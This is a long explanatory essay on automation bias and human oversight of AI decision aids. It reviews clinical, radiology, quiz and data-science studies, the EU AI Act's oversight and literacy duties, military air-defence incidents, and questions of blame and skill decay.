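A general course can teach physicians that language models invent plausible details, but not which answers contain them. In a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave some physicians information about each answer. The 72 participants, all trained in AI, worked on six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three language models of different families.

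The physicians with this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be quite small or very useful. Since both groups had been trained, the result suggests that information about reliability improved on what AI literacy alone had achieved. The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure, because the same physicians got both. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because physicians can't use a single accuracy figure to identify which three answers are wrong.

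It is less clear that the physicians' own judgement improved. They might have examined the cases marked red more closely, or just followed the colour. Their scores would look the same either way as long as the colours were right. But if they just followed the colour, they had moved their trust from one model to three others, and they would do badly whenever all of the models made the same mistake.

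Another possibility is to teach people about the particular system they use. A quiz about types of machine learning wouldn't teach a clinician that her fracture software struggles with old, healed breaks, but she could learn this from the vendor, from a record of the software's past errors, or by practising on cases with established answers. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that partly takes this approach, in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then worked through an exercise with a chatbot. Knowledge about a particular system goes out of date quickly, though. After an update, the software may read old breaks well but fail on something else, and a clinician who still discounts its advice about old breaks will reject good advice because of what she learned.

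## Do people skilled at the task judge AI advice better than beginners?

A clinician skilled at reading wrist images can reject a false report of a fracture without knowing anything about the software, because she can see that the bone is intact. But her skill also gives her a reason to ignore the software when it is right. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes earlier research in which experts tended to discount even advice better than their own judgement, while novices tended to follow even poor advice without checking it enough.

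Some of that discounting is sensible. Suppose the fracture software is right on 80 of every 100 images, and its mistakes are unrelated to the clinician's. The table shows how often the software is right when it and the clinician disagree.

| Clinician's accuracy alone | Disagreements per 100 images | Software right | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44 | 32 | 73% |
| 70% | 38 | 24 | 63% |
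| 80% | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| 90% | 26 | 8 | 31% |

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a beginner who is right 60% of the time should usually defer to it, and an expert who is right 90% of the time usually shouldn't. Over 100 cases, an expert who never deferred would reject correct advice 8 times and look averse to algorithms, but she would get 90 answers right instead of the 80 she would get by always following the AI. So a higher rejection rate among experts than among beginners doesn't by itself show that experts judge advice badly.

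### Wrong advice about X-rays and mammograms

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such images but have less training in doing so. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

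Of the radiologists, 28% got both of the cases with wrong advice wrong, and 28% got both right. Of the less specialised physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. The radiologists were therefore right in about 50% of these cases and the other physicians in about 38%. When the advice was right, the figures were roughly 90% for the radiologists and 75% for the other physicians.

The radiologists therefore did better with both kinds of advice, but the gap between their results with right and wrong advice was about as wide (40 percentage points) as the others' (38 points). As in Qazi and colleagues' first trial, nobody worked without advice, so these gaps don't show how much harm the wrong advice did.

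The radiologists rated the quality of wrong advice about one point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Yet about half of the radiologists' diagnoses were still wrong when the advice was wrong. The gap in accuracy was especially large for two cases with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs.

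A later experiment shows a clearer benefit of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated as the average of the two published rates weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions among those 40.

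| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the beginners. They did no worse when it was right, so there is no sign that skill made people reject good advice. But even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the system was wrong. A reader who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 70% of the 40 mammograms, and only the most experienced group did that well.

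The experiment also had no group working without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the figures can't be applied directly to practice because the radiologists were reacting to a simulated system.

### The same scans with and without AI

A small study from Munich, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), avoids both problems. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without a commercial AI tool, at least four weeks apart. The tool had raised at least one false alarm in half of the scans.

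| Three readers at each level | Called the site of a false alarm certainly clear, without and with AI | Aneurysms found, without and with AI | Specificity (correctly clearing patients), without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63%, 23% | 69%, 100% | 81%, 66% |
| Moderately experienced | 60%, 47% | 97%, 97% | 70%, 79% |
| Very experienced | 63%, 63% | 94%, 97% | 88%, 94% |

False alarms made the beginners less confident about images they had thought were clear, but didn't have this effect on the most experienced readers. The beginners also gained by far the most from the tool, because on their own they had missed nearly a third of the aneurysms. The experienced readers gained little because they had already found almost all the aneurysms, so this isn't evidence that they rejected good advice. There were three readers at each level, so these differences could partly reflect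 the individuals rather than their experience, and the beginners' fall in specificity was not statistically significant.

Beginners may have been right to rely on the tool so heavily. At the sites of false alarms, they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with AI and 9 times without it, but extra scans are a minor drawback compared with missing an aneurysm that could rupture. However, the researchers had chosen scans on which the tool found aneurysms or raised false alarms, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when the tool misses an aneurysm.

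AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They also spent less time on those cases, so they had less chance to use their skill.

Legal risk can reduce skilled users' control over a decision, even when they can recognise bad advice. Two of the radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences.

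### Confidence that doesn't match skill

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju) links an illusion of competence to the Dunning-Kruger effect. The illusion's effect is easiest to see when skill is held constant.

Suppose three clinicians each read 50 clear and 50 blurred images. Working alone, each would read 45 of the clear images and 25 of the blurred ones correctly. The software reads 40 of each correctly. As in Lee and Moray's model, the clinicians follow whichever they trust more, themselves or the software.

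| What the clinician believes about herself | What she does | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on every image | Keeps all her own answers | 70 |
| Right 60% of the time on every image | Follows the software throughout | 80 |
| Right 90% of the time on clear images and 50% on blurred ones | Follows the software on blurred images only | 85 |

The three have the same task skill and the same control over the decision, but their results differ by up to 15 right answers. An overconfident specialist who would get 78 images right without the software and always ignores its advice would do worse than the modest beginner in the second row.

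Physicians seem to have some idea of when they are right. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, both groups of physicians were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. But we can't conclude from this whether their confidence was accurate enough for them to judge when to follow the advice.

### Quiz experts and their AI teammates

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied reliance on AI among people who were good at the task and wanted to win. They ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round or game, every team chose two AI teammates from a pool of agents built on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

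The players made two kinds of decision. The first was whether to let an AI teammate answer on its own. A moderator read out clues, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game, and one team did so after its AI responded to a clue about a man in a multi-coloured top hat by answering "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

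An AI agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily and lost points its agents would have won. All the teams had difficulty with timing, with 73% of the decisions to mute coming later than the best moment and 18% coming earlier.

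In the second kind of decision, teams chose whether to accept an answer after seeing it. Each team answered a question, saw its two AI teammates' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. A random choice between the two AI answers would have been right 59% of the time.

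Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to use correct AI advice and that wrong advice misled them 1.7% of the time. The first rate covers decisions in which the team's first answer was wrong and at least one AI had the right one. The second covers decisions in which the team's first answer was right, although the paper's formal definition counts only those in which at least one AI was wrong. The rates correspond to about 39 missed opportunities out of 998 and 11 cases of being misled out of 666. Both rates are approximate because these published totals add up to more than the 1,440 decisions.

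Both rates look low, but they include many easy decisions. Teams often had no answer of their own, or little confidence in the one they had, so they had almost nothing to lose by taking the AI's. Splitting the results by the team's confidence is more informative.

| | Confident team | Unsure team |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer wrong, correct AI answer not adopted | 16.9% of 178 | 1.1% of 820 |
| Own answer right, switched to a wrong AI answer | 1.3% of 632 | 8.8% of 34 |

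Confident teams tended to keep their answers, whether right or wrong. Their confidence was especially harmful when one AI made the same mistake as the team and the other had the right answer. Teams failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of the 31 cases where this happened (64.5%).

The paper concludes that these experts under-relied on AI more often than they over-relied on it, but that depends on which cases are included. When neither AI agreed with the team's first answer, teams gave up a right answer in 12.9% of 62 cases and failed to correct a wrong one in 2.0% of 967. The first figure is based on only eight mistakes, but it doesn't suggest that experts are generally stubborn.

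Knowing the subject also helped players choose between AI answers. When they revised an answer and the AI teammates hadn't settled the matter by agreeing, players relied on their own knowledge about three-quarters of the time, and 91% of those final answers were right. In the few cases where they relied on the AI's stated confidence, 55% were right. These figures cover only cases where someone had offered a correct answer. One of the researchers judged the players' reasons from video recordings.

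It is less clear whether the better quiz teams were also better at using AI. In the main analysis, skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI, and middling teams struck the best balance. According to an appendix, however, highly skilled players had better-calibrated trust. Nine teams are too few to settle the question. Over the rounds, players improved from 27% to 75% at picking the right answer when their AI teammates disagreed, which suggests that experience with particular systems helped.

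### When checking takes too long

Judging a long piece of work from an AI agent takes more time than judging a short quiz answer. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) found that skilled people often spent so much time judging the agent's work that they did not finish the task. The researchers gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company 30 minutes to complete a data-science task that the company had used in hiring. All of them used the same AI coding agent. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on their answers about their own skills and experience.

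The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that doesn't record who left. Participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving, and the agent tended to build one from the same facts it then used for its predictions. For example, if it defined people who work short hours as likely to leave and then predicted leaving from working hours, its predictions would almost always match its definition but reveal nothing about who leaves. Models with this fault appeared to be about 90% accurate.

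Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but understood less of what they had made. Two novice designers handed in complete work but could not explain any of it, while one expert data scientist understood everything but completed only an eighth of the task. On average, experts' work was about 15 percentage points less complete than novices', but experts scored 51% for understanding and novices scored 22%.

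The four participants who critically guided the agent when reviewing its work were all experts. They finished only 16% of the task on average, while the nine people who reviewed the work superficially finished 79%. The time limit probably exaggerated this gap, since the original job applicants had several days, although they worked without AI.

The evidence on solution quality is weaker. Ma and colleagues say in their abstract that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants who let the agent build the model earned 52% of the available validity points, compared with 62% for those who directed the building themselves. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. Among the 15 participants who built a model, the circular fault appeared in the models of 7 of the 9 novices and 4 of the 6 experts, and none of these 11 people noticed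 it.

Skill helped little when people didn't use it. One expert handed everything to several agents, didn't look at their intermediate work and ran out of time to review the result. Trying to read the agent's output closely didn't help two novices much either. Both ended with low validity scores, and one said she couldn't really pick out problems but would keep reading.

Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. All 20 people worked for one company and did one task with one agent. Only eight were experts, so one person can change the experts' percentages by 12.5 points. Participants also reported their own expertise, so their answers may partly reflect confidence.

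### Do skilled people trust AI more?

In the same study, people with more expertise reported more trust in AI, with a correlation of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But the expertise score included how often people used AI for data science. People who trust AI presumably use it more, so the score would correlate somewhat with trust even if skill had no effect on it. People who trusted AI more were also more confident in their work, although their work was no better.

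Other evidence is mixed. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites earlier work in which expertise reduced trust in decision aids. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, while the less specialised physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. However, the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of either group's diagnoses.

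*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment with 222 physicians. This time, radiologists rated the two sources about equally, instead of rating AI lower as before. They were also more confident in their own diagnoses when they thought the advice came from AI. All the advice was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI advice would also have made them more confident when it was wrong.

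These findings give little support to the claim that skill raises trust. They give more support to the claim that skill helps people choose when to rely on advice, mainly because experienced radiologists resisted more wrong advice on mammograms and brain scans without losing the benefit of correct advice. This isn't a general rule, though. Based on one experiment, Raees and Papangelis list domain knowledge among the factors that made reliance less appropriate.

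All of these studies compared people who already differed in skill, but experienced radiologists also differ from beginners in confidence and seniority. Training randomly chosen beginners to read the images, without teaching them about the software, would help isolate the effect of skill.

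## Does a human's final say make AI-supported decisions better?

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for many decision aids. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or serves as a safety component in a regulated product. Lawmakers assumed that a competent person who can overrule such a system will prevent some of the harm it would otherwise do. Experiments support this assumption only under some conditions. On average, a person working with an AI system does worse than the better of the two would alone.

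### What the law requires

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
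- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover most of what separates effective from formal control. Neither mentions time, although "necessary support" might include it.

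Article 4, on AI literacy, isn't limited to high-risk systems. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the preamble, a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller ones in particular. The European Commission had proposed dropping the direct duty on organisations, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this weaker form.

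The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic that buys fracture software in 2027 might therefore never have to meet these duties. The weakened literacy duty is currently the only one of the three in force.

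Armed forces have a looser commitment. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States drafted, calls for AI to be used within a responsible human chain of command, but it is not legally binding. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists staff training among the measures the declaration urges. According to the Lieber Institute (2023) at West Point, 32 states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023.

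### Compared with the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 recent experiments in a preregistered analysis. They compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.39. If scores followed a bell curve, the average combination would beat about 41% of the stronger partner's results, compared with 50% if they performed equally well.

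When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved their decisions, but when the AI was better, adding people made its decisions worse.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a newer synthesis in which AI agents find the experiments, extract the results and update the analysis as more studies appear. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.52. This range overlaps with the earlier one, so the losses may not have grown. If they have, better AI systems could be the reason, because the AI would then outperform the human in more experiments. The agents worked with minimal human involvement, so any mistakes in choosing or reading studies may have affected the result.

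Requiring a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding standard. Clinician B did better with the fracture software than without it, but he fails this standard because the software alone did better still. A hospital that would never let software diagnose patients by itself might reasonably care more about his improvement.

Human oversight under Article 14 is also meant more for catching failures than for improving average accuracy. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI system that advises a person from a person who supervises an AI system. A supervisor usually watches a system that is more accurate than she is, and her job is to notice when something has gone wrong. She might make the system slightly less accurate on ordinary days but stop it when it starts to fail badly. An experiment with a few dozen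 ordinary cases would measure the lost accuracy but miss that benefit.

### When does an override pay?

In a yes-or-no decision where all mistakes are equally bad, overriding the software improves results only if more than half of the overrides are right. A clinician who is less accurate than the software is wrong most of the time when the two disagree, so she has to choose her overrides carefully. A clinician who is more accurate would do better than the software even if she always insisted on her own answer. This probably explains much of the pattern that Vaccaro and her co-authors found.

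The threshold changes when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose again that a clinic considers a missed fracture five times as bad as an unnecessary cast. The table compares two invented clinicians who each override the software 12 times.

| | Changes "no fracture" to "fracture" | Changes "fracture" to "no fracture" |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that are right | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Effect on right answers | 6 fewer | 6 more |
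| Harm prevented | 15 (3 missed fractures) | 9 (9 unnecessary casts) |
| Harm added | 9 (9 unnecessary casts) | 15 (3 missed fractures) |
| Effect on total harm | 6 less | 6 more |

The first clinician's overrides leave her patients better off even though most of those overrides are wrong, while the second's leave his patients worse off even though most are right. An experiment that measured only accuracy would rank the two clinicians in the wrong order. With these stakes, changing a report to "fracture" helps patients overall if more than one in six of the changes are right, while changing one to "no fracture" helps only if more than five in six are. A clinic could therefore let any clinician add a fracture the software missed but require a second opinion before anyone dismisses one it found.

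### Green's case against oversight rules

In 2022, Ben Green criticised policies that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people can't reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that these policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can buy a poor algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who approves each decision. Green proposed moving from human oversight to institutional oversight, in which an agency would have to justify and evaluate a system, and the public would have a democratic say in whether to approve it.

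The experiments strongly support the first objection. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, makes a similar complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He says too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias looks especially weak, because people who know about a bias may still be unable to resist it. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, AI-trained physicians still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the duty is hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a manual contains a warning, but can't easily check whether a clinician remembered it. The article also argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the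 bias.

The best reply to Green is that oversight can be useful without being reliable. An overseer who catches a quarter of a system's serious mistakes and rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one is worth having, as long as nobody treats her as the main safeguard. Article 14 fits this view because it directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after providers have met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. An overseer may also have information the system lacks, such as a patient's earlier wrist fracture, and without the power to override she couldn't use it to correct the decision.

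This answers the first objection better than the second. Oversight is an extra safeguard only if the others exist, and the Omnibus has postponed those too. Until they apply, a company can advertise its human reviewer without having met the Act's requirements on testing or data. Green's proposal would also let an agency keep the override, as long as it showed before using the system that its reviewers improve the decisions.

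### Time, information and authority

An overseer's ability to do her job depends partly on her working conditions. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points out that AI can cut the time it takes to find and strike a military target from hours to minutes or even seconds. A commander may still approve every strike but have almost no time to consider each one.

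The same problem can arise in an office. Amazon has reportedly told its junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted software changes. This puts skilled people in charge, but if AI doubles the number of changes and the number of senior engineers stays the same, the senior engineers have half as long to check each change.

Overseers also need to know how the system behaves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses Boeing's 737 Max airliner as an example. Boeing had added software to help keep the plane stable. The pilots were highly trained and could override the software, but Boeing hadn't explained the change well enough for them to know how to use that authority. They did not respond to the software's faults in the way Boeing had assumed, and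 two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

Too much information can make a situation harder to understand. When ice caused the autopilot of an Air France plane to shut off over the Atlantic in 2009, the crew received so many warnings that they struggled to recognise that the plane was stalling, and it crashed.

A second reviewer helps most when she has information of her own. Suppose two people check matches from a face recognition system, and each accepts half of the false ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, only a quarter of the false matches get past both. If both trust the same misleading confidence score, as many as half could get through. The two-person rule in Article 14 requires separate verification, but two people who look at the same screen separately may still make the same mistake.

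The two largest makers of airliners disagree about who should have the final say. Airbus planes have hard limits that stop pilots from flying in ways that could damage the plane or make it uncontrollable. Boeing planes warn pilots but let them exceed the limits if they insist. Both companies have strong safety records, so this evidence doesn't suggest that giving the human more authority is always safer. Kahn and her co-authors conclude that either approach can work if the company applies it consistently and pilots understand it.

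### Two air-defence systems

CSET's military cases concern two similar systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS. Both detect aircraft and missiles, classify them as friendly, unknown or hostile, and can fire by themselves or leave that decision to a person.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgement. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews a reason to trust it. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a target it had misidentified. These crews had formal control, but they had learned to react quickly and not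 to question the system. A 2005 investigation also blamed Patriot's displays and software, so better-trained crews might still have struggled.

The Navy relied more on its sailors. Several qualified people worked on identifying each contact, even when AEGIS was in an automatic mode. Yet in 1988 the crew of an AEGIS ship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown the plane climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

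The evidence that the Navy trained its crews to trust the machine too little is weaker than the evidence that the Army trained its crews to trust it too much. Kahn and her co-authors support their account of the Navy's attitude with a training manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it isn't evidence of how that crew had trained. They also write that the crew did not seem to recognise the correct information, which is different from rejecting it. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship the year before, so stress and expectation may explain more than distrust of the system does.

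Doubting the equipment does not necessarily make people more cautious either. The 1991 manual warned that the electronic device for recognising friendly aircraft might not be working properly, but it still required crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they received no correct reply.

These accidents show that a human final say can fail whether the machine is right or wrong. But they are only a few cases from decades in which both systems mostly worked well. We can't tell from them which approach makes fewer mistakes, because nobody has counted the disasters that either kind of crew prevented.

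### Does it help to decide first?

One popular way to protect people's judgement is to make them record an answer before they see the system's. Some participants in Schaffernak and colleagues' study of eye consultations wanted their doctors to do this. Spillner and colleagues tested it online with 298 people, who imagined working in a university's student support office. They read data such as grades and unpaid fees for 15 real students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. The researchers set the system's predictions so that 11 were right and 4 were wrong.

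Half of the participants saw the prediction immediately, and half decided first, then saw it and could change their minds. Deciding first made people more likely to end up agreeing with the system when it was wrong. The odds were about 1.6 times as high, which would be roughly a rise from 45% to 56%. The researchers suggest that people who had already thought hard about a case were more open to a second opinion, even a bad one.

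Giving people the final say did not make decisions more accurate on average than the system alone. Participants who decided first were right 67% of the time before they saw the prediction. Across the whole study, final answers were right 73% of the time, the same as the system. The published averages imply that people accepted about 82% of the right predictions and about half of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but rejecting right predictions added about as many errors as rejecting wrong ones removed.

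This is one experiment, and every participant saw the same four wrong predictions. The measure of over-reliance also includes cases where a participant's own first answer was the same as the system's wrong one. Some participants may have become more attached to their own mistake because the system gave the same answer, without ever deferring to the system.

Spillner and colleagues describe two earlier studies with more encouraging results. In one, people who decided first relied less on wrong advice, and in the other, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often. Deciding first may help most when the first answer is good, as a specialist's often is. Spillner and colleagues found no sign of this among their own participants, but they asked people to rate their own knowledge, which may have measured confidence more than skill. People who rated their knowledge higher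 reported more trust in the system but relied on it about as much as everyone else.

### Explanations and responsibility

Explanations could help an overseer catch an AI's mistakes. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from a real machine-learning model. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce clear mistakes. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the model's answer.

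The explanations made the system seem more transparent, which had two opposing effects on how often people gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. After the researchers controlled for people's other attitudes, those who found the system more transparent did this less often. But they also considered the system more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people with those attitudes did it more often. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people accepted a correction they needed.

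People tend to think more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision, so someone who feels that the machine shares responsibility has less reason to check the decision. If that is right, giving a person the final say won't make her careful unless she also feels responsible for the decision.

However, the researchers controlled only who saw the explanations. They measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so people who had already followed the system's advice may have described it as competent and responsible to justify their choice. The task was also an online experiment about a used car, so participants had little accountability for their decisions.

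Explanations may also work differently in different workflows. Half of Spillner and colleagues' participants saw the three facts about each student that best supported the prediction. Among them, average trust on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.34 if they decided first and 3.09 if they saw the prediction immediately. Without explanations, the figures were 3.20 and 3.25. Explanations therefore went with higher trust when people decided first and lower trust when they saw the prediction immediately, but had no significant effect on reliance in either workflow. A company that tested an explanation in one workflow and sold it in another could easily get a different result.

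### Giving up the judgement altogether

These measures all assume that the person has her own judgement to protect. In February 2026, Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for cases where she doesn't. According to The Straits Times, the term describes someone who gives up cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgement as her own.

Surrender in Shaw and Nave's sense is more extreme than some forms of automation bias. Clinician B read each X-ray and reached an answer, then sometimes abandoned it for a worse one. A clinician who surrendered would never form her own opinion about the fracture, but might sincerely describe the software's answer as what she thought. Asking whether she agreed with the software would not reveal this, because she would always believe that she did.

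Requiring users to decide before they see the AI's answer would at least make them produce one of their own, whether or not it reduced over-reliance. This would be less useful with a chatbot, since they could ask it for their first answer too. Calling this behaviour "surrender" doesn't establish how common it is, and some surrender is sensible. Most people who use a calculator don't work out the answer themselves first, and would gain little by doing so.

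### Does control help only skilled users?

The meta-analysis suggests that control helps mainly when the person is better at the task than the machine, so the person's skill has to be judged relative to the machine's. Suppose a clinician is right 90% of the time and her software 80%, so she is right in most of their disagreements. If an update raises the software to 95% and their mistakes are unrelated, she is right in only 32% of them. Her skill hasn't changed, but a habit of insisting on her own answer now harms her patients. To ensure that its overseers have the "necessary competence", a hospital would have to compare their accuracy with that of each new version of the software.

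But someone with modest skill can improve on a stronger system if she knows where it fails or has information it lacks. Clinician A, for example, was less accurate than the software but still improved on its results, because she could tell which of its answers to reject.

High skill isn't enough either, as the 737 Max pilots show. The West Point cadets also suggest that competence isn't a single thing, since they followed less wrong advice than the public but did not clearly accept more of the right advice. So control helps people who can recognise the system's mistakes and are in a position to act on them. Task skill is one of the best ways to become such a person, but not the only one.

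This conclusion is still partly a guess, because the experiments Vaccaro and her co-authors compared differed in many ways besides whether the human or the AI was stronger, and none of the experiments above varied both skill and the power to override. A better test would randomly assign beginners to four groups, with or without training and with or without the power to override the system, and compare their decisions. If control helps only skilled users, the power to override should improve decisions only among the trained, and may make the untrained users' decisions worse.

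### Who takes the blame?

When a decision goes wrong, people are likely to blame whoever had the final say. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper that The Straits Times quotes. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Similarly, a person in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, whether or not anyone intended this.

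Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that Americans usually hold drivers responsible for car crashes, but that people often blame the software when a car was driving itself. Both reactions can miss part of the cause. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel. Regulators who later investigated hundreds of Autopilot crashes found that drivers had misused the system in foreseeable ways and that its design did not do enough to keep them engaged.

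People can even take the blame for a system they had no power to correct. The British Post Office's faulty accounting software, which was not an AI system, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. Those who could have questioned the software's figures accepted them despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, finding it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

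The tracing condition for meaningful human control rules out blaming someone who didn't understand the system. Fairness also seems to require that the person had a realistic chance to act. A clinician who ignored an obvious fracture because she was on her phone deserves blame, but one who had twenty seconds per image and a manager who discouraged overrides deserves much less, and the manager deserves more.

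Once Article 26 applies, deployers will have to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically for at least six months, if those logs are under their control. Depending on what the system records, the logs could help to distinguish real control from merely formal control. If they show that a clinician had to approve 180 images an hour, she has good evidence that her control was only formal, even if the hospital told every patient that a doctor made the final decision.

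## What happens to skill and control as people rely on AI for longer?

Most of the experiments above lasted no more than a few hours, so they provide little evidence about how people change over time. A clinician may use the same fracture software for years. The more she trusts it, the more she relies on it and the less she practises reading images herself. Even if her trust was well placed at first, her reading could get worse from lack of practice, leaving her less able to judge the software's advice or overrule it well.

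### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that engineers automate most of a job and leave the operator the tasks they can't automate, such as taking over when the machine fails. The operator no longer practises the skills she will need in an emergency, and she spends much of her day monitoring, which is exhausting. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the need to train operators, because they must be ready for rare but crucial interventions.

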